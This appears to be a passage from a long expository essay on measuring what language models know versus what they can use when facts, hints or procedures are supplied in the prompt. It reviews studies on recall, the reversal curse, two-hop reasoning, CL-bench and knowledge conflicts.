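Many individual answers can also change while the average score stays steady. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on Jiang and Zhai's original statements and 72% on the reworded ones, but for about a third of the pairs it answered only one of the two versions correctly. When people checked the answers that Hua and colleagues had collected, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 phrasings. A researcher who lists the questions that a hint "fixed" will therefore include some that the model would have answered correctly after any change to the prompt. To separate these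 from the questions that the hint itself fixed, the researcher has to run each question several times with the hint and several times with the placebo.

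## Whether the fact was missing or only not recalled

Suppose a model gets the potassium chlorate question wrong in every run without the balanced equation and right in every run with it. The hint fixed the answer, but the score with the equation supplied would be the same whether the equation was missing from the model's weights or was there and the model didn't recall it.

The two causes call for different remedies, and the difference also matters to anyone who treats the score with supplied facts as a ceiling. Suppose a model scores 40 unaided and 80 with the facts in the prompt. If it already knew the facts but didn't recall them, 40 is its score with that knowledge, so a developer can't conclude that the model would get close to 80 once it had the knowledge.

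### How often models fail to recall stored facts

Calderon and colleagues tested separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, cut off just before the answer, and had it finish the sentence or answer a question about it. They then asked four questions about the fact without the text, with two wordings in each direction (where Oasis first played, and who first played at the Boardwalk). A model counted as knowing the fact only if most of its answers to each of the four questions were right.

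By this test, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26 to 34% of them. When they reasoned before answering, they still missed 11 to 12%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. A benchmark built on obscure facts could therefore show a large gain from supplied text even if the model had stored nearly all of those facts.

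A fact supplied in the prompt is more likely to be one the model hasn't stored if the model is small. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had failed to store about 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

The test for storage is itself a kind of hint, since the text before the fact, about a hundred words, might let a model work out the answer. But Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess, and another result suggests that the test distinguishes stored facts from missing ones. When the strongest models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored.

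### Facts from another model's reasoning

KRUX, a method from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, applies the distinction to supplied facts. It works in three steps:

1. A source model, such as DeepSeek-R1, answers a science question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1 reads that reasoning and lists every fact in it as a standalone sentence that would hold beyond this one question.
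3. The researchers put the list in front of the question and give both to the model they are testing.

The list contains whatever the source model happened to think of, including any mistakes, because nobody checks it against a model solution.

They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of each that they had trained further on examples of R1's reasoning. One version of each learned from about 462,000 mathematics problems, another from about 512,000 science and engineering questions, and a third from both sets. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the original Qwen's score rose from 35.3% to 47.2% when it was given R1's facts in the prompt, and the original Llama's rose from 28.1% to 43.6%.

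| Model | GPQA score with facts from its own reasoning | With facts from R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, trained on mathematics | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen, trained on both sets | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama, trained on mathematics | 36.2 | 53.8 |
| Llama, trained on both sets | 39.4 | 54.7 |

The original models did better with R1's facts than any of the further-trained versions did without them, so a page of facts helped more than training on half a million examples of reasoning. But facts alone don't explain the results, because with the same facts from R1, the original Qwen still got more than half the questions wrong and scored about six points below the maths-trained version.

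### How well the checks hold up

These results mean little if the lists give away the answers, so Li, Liu and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They read the facts from 300 pieces of reasoning and found none that exposed an answer or referred to a particular option. That is hard to accept given one of their printed examples. The question describes a gene therapy that makes cells skip a faulty stretch of a gene, and asks which of four structures the therapy does not involve. The answer is R-loops. R1's list includes the statement that R-loops are not directly involved in splicing, the process that the therapy alters. It also describes another option as unrelated, which leaves two of the four options to choose between. The list from Qwen's own reasoning includes the statement that the procedure doesn't involve R-loops.

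They also gave each original model the facts from its own reasoning. The scores barely moved (from 35.3% to 34.2% for Qwen and from 28.1% to 29.1% for Llama), which they took as a sign that the lists don't leak answers. This is a good placebo test, because it shows that adding a list of scientific statements doesn't by itself raise the score. But it tests leakage poorly, because a model's own list can leak only the answer that the model already gave. If Qwen wrongly chooses option B and its list hints at B, it will choose B again and its score won't change. R1's lists could raise the score by leaking R1's answers, which are presumably right far more often.

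The order of the facts made little difference. Across five random orders, the original models' GPQA scores with R1's facts had a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points. Which model wrote the lists of facts mattered more. Compared with Qwen's own facts, R1's facts raised Qwen's score by 13.0 points when R1 wrote both lists, by 11.7 when Gemini 3 Flash did, and by 8.5 when a Qwen3 model did. R1's facts helped in every case, but the measured gain was about a third smaller when the Qwen3 model wrote the lists than when R1 did.

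The last check used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The researchers mixed the facts for each question with facts from five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain over its own facts fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. For the maths-trained Llama it fell from 9.4 to 3.6. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that hints to a particular solution would not have survived the mixing. But mixing, like shuffling, leaves any sentence that gives away the answer in the list. The drop is more interesting than what survived, because it suggests that part of the benefit came from seeing only the facts that R1 had thought relevant. (Some of it may simply be distraction.)

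### Which facts the model already knew

R1's facts could have helped because the models lacked them or because the models had failed to recall them, and Li, Liu and colleagues say that this part of their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. They then considered why their maths-trained models did better on science questions than the originals, despite having seen no additional science. The maths training may have included some useful facts, or it may have made the models better at recalling facts they already had.

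They took the facts from the maths-trained models' reasoning and had a language model turn each into a multiple-choice question with four to six wrong answers. "What causes hyperfine structure in EPR spectroscopy?" is one of these. Both versions of each model then answered the questions:

| Source of the facts | Original Qwen | Maths-trained Qwen | Original Llama | Maths-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
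| Reasoning on GPQA | 72.3% | 73.0% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Reasoning on MMLU-Pro | 82.5% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 74.1% |

The original models recognised the facts about as often as the maths-trained ones. Yet on MMLU-Pro, the original Qwen scored 63.7% when given facts from the maths-trained version and 59.0% when given facts from its own reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason makes it better at recalling what it already knows.

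The recall test supports the first half of that argument well. Mathematics training doesn't seem to have added much science knowledge, so new facts are unlikely to explain why the maths-trained models improved. The test is weaker evidence about why their facts helped the original Qwen, because it gives only averages. The printed list from the maths-trained Qwen has seven facts. If a model gets each fact right with a probability of 82.5%, independently of the others, it gets all seven right only about 26% of the time (0.825⁷), so most lists of that length would contain at least one fact that the original model got wrong. The gain of 4.7 points amounts to about 65 of the 1,400 questions, and on those questions the help could have come from a fact the original model lacked. Ruling this out would require showing that the gain remains on questions where the original model got every listed fact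 right.

Leakage could also produce this pattern. The maths-trained Qwen scored 66.9% with its own facts, so it reached more correct conclusions than the original model. If its lists of facts contained traces of those conclusions, the original model's score would have risen towards 66.9%, as it did.

The recall questions came from the small models' facts, not R1's, so they don't cover the largest gain or show how many of R1's facts Qwen and Llama had already stored. R1 is a far bigger model, so its facts probably included some that the smaller models had never stored.

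### Choosing the right fact

The two explanations may also be harder to separate than they look. Another question from the benchmarks of Li, Liu and colleagues starts with the decomposition of 49 g of potassium chlorate, as in the earlier example, but adds an unnamed metal. The solver has to infer that the metal is probably aluminium, because it is amphoteric (able to react with both acids and bases) and abundant in the Earth's crust. A model might have learned that aluminium is amphoteric and still not recall it here. Putting "aluminium is amphoteric" in the prompt would fix the error, but it would also give away which metal to consider.

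On this view, choosing the right facts is part of the reasoning. A supplied list then gives the model both the knowledge and the selection, which is a form of leakage if the selection was part of the test. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that key facts from a strong model may narrow the search whether or not the weaker model knew them.

Models sometimes seem to fail because they don't use a fact they know. Many leading models, asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, have recommended walking, although they almost certainly know that the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models on 100 scenarios with an unstated requirement of this type. Stating the requirement raised accuracy by 2 to 29 points more than adding a neutral sentence of similar length did. A researcher who saw only the 29-point gain, for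 Llama 4, could mistake it for evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

Getting a model to bring up the fact isn't always enough either. When the researchers told models to list the preconditions before answering, or to break the goal into parts, accuracy rose by only about four points, and it fell by about 40 points on altered scenarios where the requirement no longer applied. The models mentioned the requirement but didn't recognize when it mattered, so judgement was harder for them here than recall.

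The clearest evidence that a model can fail to use a fact it has stored comes from *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026), which wrote new facts into a memory module attached to a model, then asked questions that required combining two of them. The model got 13 of 50 right, and 27 when the prompt included the linking fact. That fact was already in the memory, and the model could produce facts from there when asked for them directly, so missing knowledge can't explain the 14 extra correct answers. This was a single run on 50 questions with an unusual form of storage, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is in ordinary models.

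Other evidence suggests that selection is only part of the difficulty. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the solutions to university science problems into short steps, each with a question and an answer. On problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, the model usually had an accuracy of 80 to 90% on a single step when it was given the earlier steps and the next question. Giving it a list of the step questions alone helped much less than giving it the questions with their answers, although the list should have repaired most of its solutions if its main weakness were choosing what to work out next. Often, a single step with its answer helped nearly as much as a long run of questions without answers.

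Ordinary slips may account for much of this. The failed text-only problems had about 11 steps on average, and a model that gets each step right 85% of the time will complete 11 in a row only about 17% of the time. But the steps mix facts with calculations, so the experiment can't show how many slips were failures of recall.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured recall more directly in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*. They had four strong models list the facts needed for each MMLU question, then counted how many of those facts appeared in other models' reasoning. Llama 3 8B mentioned 87% of the needed facts when its answer was right and 76% when it was wrong. For a small Qwen model trained on R1's output, the figures were 76% and 49%. Wrong answers included fewer of the needed facts, though Llama's still included most of them. Harder questions could lower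 both recall and accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show that the missing facts caused the errors.

A supplied fact may also be one the model already knew, which helps by reminding it of the different fact it needed. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) collected the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning about simple questions, and removed any statement that linked the answer to the question. They then switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model named the wrong tenth king of Nepal on its own, but the right one after reading a list of the first nine. Meaningless text of similar length didn't help with this question, and real facts helped considerably more than meaningless text on both benchmarks they used.

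The answer is the tenth name, which the model had evidently stored. The other nine came from the model's own reasoning, so it already had those too. A researcher who saw only the improved score might conclude that the model had lacked the facts on the list.

### Testing each fact before supplying it

A more direct approach is to test what the model knows before supplying any facts. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. They break each question into the separate facts it requires, four or five on average, and ask the model about each fact ten times. They count a fact as known if the correct answer is the model's most frequent one. They then prompt the model with the original question and only the facts it didn't know.

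The cut-off turned out to matter little, because most models gave the right answer either nearly every time or almost never. The benchmark has 500 questions of each of three types: chains of facts from the database Wikidata, programming tasks that depend on particular software functions, and mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers without help and with the unknown facts:

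| Model | Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8 → 93.7 | 48.0 → 49.2 | 94.0 → 98.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8 → 91.6 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 85.0 → 87.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 → 90.9 | 24.3 → 26.3 | 58.6 → 57.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6 → 34.0 | 29.3 → 27.1 | 40.4 → 40.2 |

Unknown facts account for most of the errors that GPT-4.1 mini and the Qwen models made on the Wikidata questions. Many of those facts were probably absent from the weights, since the questions used data from September 2025 and the models' training data ended between December 2023 and September 2024. In programming, unknown facts made almost no difference, so something else caused the errors. Llama showed no clear gain on any of the three tasks, though it lacked many of the facts. It may have been bad at using the facts it was given.

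The design supplies only facts that the model got wrong when asked, so it doesn't help with facts that the model knows but doesn't think of, which is the failure in the car wash scenarios. Feng and colleagues found such failures when they traced where each chain of reasoning first went wrong. Depending on the type of question, 8 to 15% of the required facts were the first point of failure, and these included facts that the model had gotten right in the first stage.

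The word "unknown" also needs care, because the result depends on how researchers test for a fact. Each of the methods so far can err in its own way:

| Test | When the model counts as having the fact | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, as used by Feng and colleagues | The right answer is the most frequent of ten | Stored facts that are hard to recall look missing |
| Multiple choice, as in KRUX | The model picks the right option | Lucky guesses and elimination look like knowledge |
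| Finishing the original text, as used by Calderon and colleagues | Most of eight attempts are right | The text may let the model work out the fact |

If the model gets a fact wrong when asked directly but right on one of the other tests, it may well have stored the fact but have trouble recalling it. If it gets the fact wrong on all three, the fact is probably missing.

The second stage could separate the causes as well. *From Storage to Access* (2026) shows one way to keep such a comparison clean. The model that answers stays fixed and receives an incomplete set of facts, and the only thing that changes is the linking facts added to it. Someone could combine this with the first stage used by Feng and colleagues and supply the known and unknown facts separately. The scores here are invented:

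| Facts added to the prompt | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Only facts the model got wrong when asked | 52 |
| Only facts the model got right when asked | 55 |
| All of them | 70 |

Supplying facts the model lacks fixes 12 questions, while reminding it of facts it already knows fixes 15. If these are different questions, another three need both. The ordinary supplied score would show only the rise from 40 to 70, so a developer might spend the whole budget on teaching new facts even though half of the gain came from reminders.

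The first stage has to take place in separate conversations, or the model's own answers will stay in the prompt and act as hints. Even then, the 15 questions would not show whether the model had failed to recall the facts or failed to see that they were relevant. One way to find out would be to supply the known facts among many others that the model also knows. If the gain disappears, the model probably needed someone to pick out the relevant facts.

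## Whether using a fact from the prompt equals knowing it

Giving a model every fact it lacks yields a fair estimate of what it could do with that knowledge only if reading a fact in the prompt works as well as having learned it. Ordinary benchmark questions can't test this because nobody knows for certain which of the facts a model learned in training, so researchers invent facts. They put these facts in the prompt of one copy of a model, teach them to another copy by fine-tuning, and ask both copies the same questions. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small set of new texts, which changes its weights.

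In most of these experiments, the copy of the model given the facts in the prompt does better, sometimes by a wide margin. But there are exceptions, and models also fail at many tasks even when the prompt contains everything they need.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictional people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Half of the test facts gave the description first, as here, and half gave the name first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions. For comparison, they gave GPT-3 without fine-tuning one statement at a time in the prompt, after three solved examples, and asked for it in reverse. These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest version of GPT-3:

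| Order of the statement | Learned, asked in the same order | Learned, asked in reverse | Read in the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

After training on the fact that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Hawthorne, the model could say who composed it but almost never what Hawthorne was known for. When the training facts put the name first and the question gave the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A but does not reward it for predicting A after B. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model has access to both A and B.

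The comparison favoured the prompt, because the model that read the statement had only one relevant fact to consider. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer by putting the whole set of statements in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash then chose the right name from four almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same statements, it was almost always wrong, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. It tended to choose names that had come at the end of a training sentence.

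Reading the facts had a smaller advantage over learning them when Lampinen and colleagues used comparisons between made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). The advantage was much larger on syllogisms, where the model had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. They then built a larger invented world from real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing all the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right in this world, perhaps because other facts in the training texts pointed to the same answer. When the texts gave only one fact about a category and the questions asked what followed from it, reading had almost no advantage.

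The reversal curse also seems to affect facts that models learn in their main training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. Newer models have presumably seen most well-known facts in both orders, which hides the problem, but it can still appear with obscure facts, such as Oasis's first gig at the Boardwalk. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that even training on the whole internet wouldn't remove the problem, because so many facts are rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

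### Two facts learned separately

A model may also be unable to combine facts it has learned. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two facts in each pair never appeared in the same training text. The training also included solved questions about 450 other couples, so the models had practice with questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

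The four models could recall each fact and usually answered the combined question correctly if they wrote out their reasoning first. When they had to answer immediately, none did better than chance. But Llama 3 8B got some of these questions right without fine-tuning when both facts were in its prompt, shuffled together with facts about ten other couples.

It makes sense that reasoning first gives different results from answering at once, because written reasoning puts facts the model has learned into the text it reads. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", it can read Hay's name as it continues, so it no longer has to combine two facts inside its weights.

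In another experiment, one of the two facts was invented and the other was real. For example, Llama 3 8B learned the favourite programming languages of fictional people and had to name the creator of each person's favourite language. It recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and about 65% of the real ones, but without written reasoning it answered only about 20% of the combined questions correctly.

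Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, offers an explanation for this. Suppose a model learns by fine-tuning that a person is now a citizen of Japan. It can state this new fact 97 to 100% of the time, but when asked immediately for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the head of state of the old country, or just answers "Japan". Shi compared three ways in which models could have acquired the first fact, using 213 questions of this type:

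| How the model acquired the first fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Shi's modified fine-tuning | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The first row comes from questions about the old facts, so its answers differ from those in the other rows, which could explain some of the gap. In a more direct experiment, Shi replaced the models' internal state at the words "that person's country" with the state that arises when a model reads the word "Japan". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 21–28% to about 55%, so the models could evidently do the second step. Fine-tuning had stored "Japan" in a form the models could output, but the second step needed the form that arises when a model reads the word. Shi's modified fine-tuning teaches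 the model to produce that form. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's upper layers mostly learn to turn such facts into outputs, not to reason with them.

A fact in the prompt already has this form, so a model can score much higher when given the facts than it would after learning them. The table also shows that "having learned a fact" covers several different conditions. A model can use a fact from its original training better than one from a short course of fine-tuning, but with better fine-tuning the reverse can be true.

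Newer models are much better at combining facts from their original training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. (Gemini's score includes 14 points gained by adding a count to 300 after the question, and the software may have hidden some reasoning.) Reading the facts still worked better than recalling them. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 from memory, but it answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly when the prompt repeated the question and included tables of all the possible facts for each step. The tables made the task easier because the model only had to match one entry to the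 next.

Most current models reason before they answer, which narrows the gap between using facts from the prompt and using facts learned in training, but doesn't close it, because a model can't write out a fact it fails to recall. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its policies may therefore get worse answers than it got by putting the policies in the prompt, especially to questions that reverse a stated rule or combine two rules from different documents.

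A model that falls short of the supplied score doesn't disprove the view that this score is a ceiling. But Lampinen and colleagues found a way of training that can exceed it. They had a model read the documents and write down rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added these to the fine-tuning texts. In many of their tests with the larger invented world, the model trained on the expanded texts did better than the one with the facts in its prompt.

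### When reading is not enough

Ordinary fine-tuning on facts sometimes works better than putting them in the prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their tests with a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, it did better on some types of question, including syllogisms, after fine-tuning on the facts than with the facts in its prompt. Unfamiliar words can also make text harder for a model to use. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the larger model scored considerably lower with the whole set of statements in its prompt. They suspect that models use a long prompt less well when they have no prior sense of what its words mean.

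CL-bench, built by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, is the largest test of how well models use new knowledge from a prompt. Experts wrote 500 texts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have learned, and 1,899 tasks that depend on those texts. They invented some of the knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and got the rest by altering real material or using obscure and very recent sources. A model might have to decide a court case under the fictional laws, follow the manual of an unfamiliar product, or work out a physical law from experimental data. Each text and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. The average prompt had about 10,000 tokens, and just over half of the tasks built on earlier tasks about the same text.

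Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Gemini 3 Pro solved 15.8%. In a check without the texts, one model solved less than 1%, so what little success the models had came from reading the texts. The models did worst when they had to infer rules from data or simulations, solving 11.8% of the tasks on average. More reasoning helped only a little, with GPT-5.1 rising from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort.

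Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of failure, and a single answer could have several types. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the text, 61.5% misapplied something from it, and 35.3% broke instructions about format. Better models tended to ignore less of the text, but misapplication was about equally common across models. Refusals were at most 3.3% for every model.

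In one task, the text was a manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command and offered a safe alternative. But it left out the airspace request that the manual required and didn't enter the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria, which counted as a failure.

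The scoring makes the results look worse than most people would expect, because an answer that misses even one criterion counts as a failure. Tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each with a probability of 96% would solve only about half of the tasks. The judge, GPT-5.1, gave verdicts that agreed with the criteria more than 90% of the time when people checked them, but a single wrong verdict can make a correct answer count as a failure.

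Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) later reran GPT-5.1 at medium effort in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. The model met 76.0% of the individual criteria but solved 22.6% of the tasks. It missed only one criterion on 281 tasks, and counting those as solved would raise the share solved to about 37%.

Zhong and colleagues also classified the criteria by what they tested. They found that 22.6% clearly concerned the content of the answer, 55.4% concerned local rules about what a valid answer must include or how the model must produce it, and the rest were ambiguous. For example, a text might require a particular warning label in a log whenever an event number is missing. A model that identifies the gap but omits the label fails, even though it understood the events.

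The model had a way to know most of these rules, because Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the criteria about local rules to the task or the text. But the user's request gave no clue to 76.7% of them, so the model had to notice for itself that a rule somewhere in the text applied. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to list the rules before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of those that the criteria tested. They then had the model write its answer with the list in view, check it against the list and repair any violations. This raised the share of solved tasks from 22.6% to 28.1%, while none of 12 other methods, including better search and general self-correction, added more than one percentage point.

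So GPT-5.1's original score wasn't the limit of what it could do even with those texts. The researchers got a better result without adding any knowledge, by changing how the model used what it had read. CL-bench shows that a model can have a complete text on an unfamiliar subject and still be far from competent in it. Nobody trained a model on the fictional laws, so the benchmark doesn't show that such a model would do better.

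The scores are dated because all ten models came out in 2025 and companies have since released several generations of stronger ones. The benchmark's public leaderboard, which Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page follows, is a better guide to current performance than the original table.

### When the text contradicts what the model has learned

The facts in CL-bench were mostly new to the models. A different problem arises when a model has already learned something that contradicts the supplied text. This is common because a hint is most useful when the model would otherwise be wrong, and wrong answers often come from learned errors rather than missing information.

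Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, studied conflicts between the prompt and a model's own answers in six models, including GPT-5.2. They first looked for questions to which a model consistently gave one answer and rejected the alternatives. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

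The effect of a conflict between the passage and the model's memory depended on the task. It was small when the model only had to copy a sentence. When the instructions were to answer from the passage alone, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted what they would have answered from memory, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its memory. When the instructions were to ignore the passage and answer from memory, the passage still influenced the models' answers. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with matching passages, 71.8% with absurd contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones.

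The last figure may exaggerate the failure, because the plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model that changed its answer after reading one failed to follow the instructions, but it wasn't necessarily accepting a false answer. Still, the results show that either the text or the model's prior belief can influence its answer.

One correct fact may therefore raise the supplied score less than another for reasons unrelated to its importance. A model that doesn't know how many moles of oxygen the potassium chlorate reaction releases will probably accept the balanced equation in its prompt, but a model that has learned a wrong equation may keep using that one. The supplied score would then be too low, because a model that had properly learned the right equation wouldn't have the wrong one interfering. Sun and colleagues found that repeating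 the passage made models follow it more often, so part of this loss is avoidable.

A passage that contradicts the judge model's beliefs can also distort the scoring. When Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, it sometimes marked answers wrong because they contradicted its beliefs, even though they matched the passage and the answer key. In one such case, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with a human judge less often than two human judges agreed with each other.

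### Changing the fact to see whether the answer follows

Researchers can use conflict deliberately to find out whether a model relies on the supplied text. They change a fact in the prompt and check whether the answer changes with it. In the potassium chlorate problem, the true molar mass of 122.5 g per mole leads to 19.2 g of oxygen. If the prompt gives it as 245 g per mole, then 49 g is only 0.2 mol, which yields 0.3 mol of oxygen, or 9.6 g. The pattern of answers across three versions of the prompt suggests where the model got its figure:

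| Question alone | With the true value | With the altered value | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19.2 g | 9.6 g | The model needed the value and took it from the prompt |
| 19.2 g | 19.2 g | 9.6 g | The model had learned the value but used the one in the prompt |
| 19.2 g | 19.2 g | 19.2 g | The model used its own value, perhaps because it noticed the error |
| Wrong | 19.2 g | 19.2 g | The text reminded the model of something it had already learned |

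An answer of 9.6 g is strong evidence that the model used the number in the prompt, since it is unlikely to produce that figure otherwise. The test usefully complements a comparison of scores, which can't distinguish the first row from the last. Each version still needs several runs.

The test doesn't show that the model lacked the true fact. In the second row it had the right value and used the false one anyway, just as GPT-5.2 often followed a passage when it had a consistent answer of its own. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the text. A model with some knowledge of chemistry may check the molar mass, find that it is twice the correct value, and fix it. Many users would want this correction, although the test would count it as a failure to follow the prompt.

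Invented facts avoid this difficulty because the model has no existing belief that conflicts with them. But a model that substitutes 245 for 122.5 has shown only that it can use a number from the prompt in a calculation, not that it can reverse the fact, combine it with others or notice when it matters. In the fine-tuning experiments, these abilities didn't always occur together.

### What a learned fact adds

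A model can use a fact it has learned without anyone supplying it. Suppose a question asks how much oxygen 49 g of "the oxidiser in match heads" would release. A model that has learned that this oxidiser is usually potassium chlorate can go on to use the equation, while a model that depends on its prompt needs a person or a search tool to recognise that the equation is relevant. However, a model can still fail to use a fact it has learned, as the car wash question showed.

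A model can also combine many learned facts more easily, at least in principle, because nobody has to collect them first. If a question depends on five facts and a search tool finds each with 90% probability, independently of the others, the prompt will contain all five only about 59% of the time. A researcher who supplies exactly the right five facts avoids this problem. A learned fact is also available in every later task without taking up space in the prompt.

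These advantages apply only to facts that a model has learned well. A model fine-tuned on just a few paraphrases of a fact may be able to repeat it but do almost nothing else with it. Such a model uses the fact less well than one that reads it in the prompt when needed.

For many purposes, the comparison with learning may not matter. A company that runs an assistant with a good search tool wants to know how well the model uses the documents it receives, and the score with supplied facts measures that directly. Dou and colleagues argue for supplying knowledge in the prompt because it takes effect immediately, while fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model forget other things. The prompt also suits facts that change often, such as prices or the latest news.

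This is a good reply when the search tool can find a document that answers the user's question. It is weaker when the model has to follow rules that nobody mentions. An operator who asks for an urgent drone delivery won't ask about airspace, so a search based on the request may not return the manual's page on airspace. In CL-bench, the whole manual was in the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro still left out the airspace request.

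## What a supplied plan or procedure leaves untested

Gemini 3 Pro left out the airspace request, which was a step in a written procedure. Following a procedure takes an ability of its own, as Ryle argued in general terms in 1945.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult rules badly, by picking the wrong one or by misjudging how the right one applies to the case. If consulting a rule well required first consulting another rule, that rule would require yet another, and nobody would ever act. At some point a person must simply be able to apply a rule. Ryle's example was a chess player who learns every maxim a stronger player can teach, recites them all correctly, and still plays badly.

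A plan for the potassium chlorate problem has the same weakness. "Apply the ratio in the balanced equation" helps only if the model can tell which numbers in the equation form the ratio. A longer plan could add "divide the number in front of the oxygen by the number in front of the potassium chlorate", but the model must still find those two numbers among the three in the equation and divide them in the right order. More detailed instructions make each step smaller, but the model must always carry out some steps itself.

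Some philosophers reject the regress because people often act on what they know without consulting it first. Even if they are right, a written plan only describes a method, and a model that receives one still has to read it, match it to the task and carry it out. Experiments can show how much of the difficulty lies in those steps.

### Puzzles with the method supplied

The best-known experiment is in *The Illusion of Thinking*, where Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave models puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

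A short method solves the puzzle at any size. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the nine on top of it. The player moves the nine the same way, by first moving the top eight, and so on down to one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

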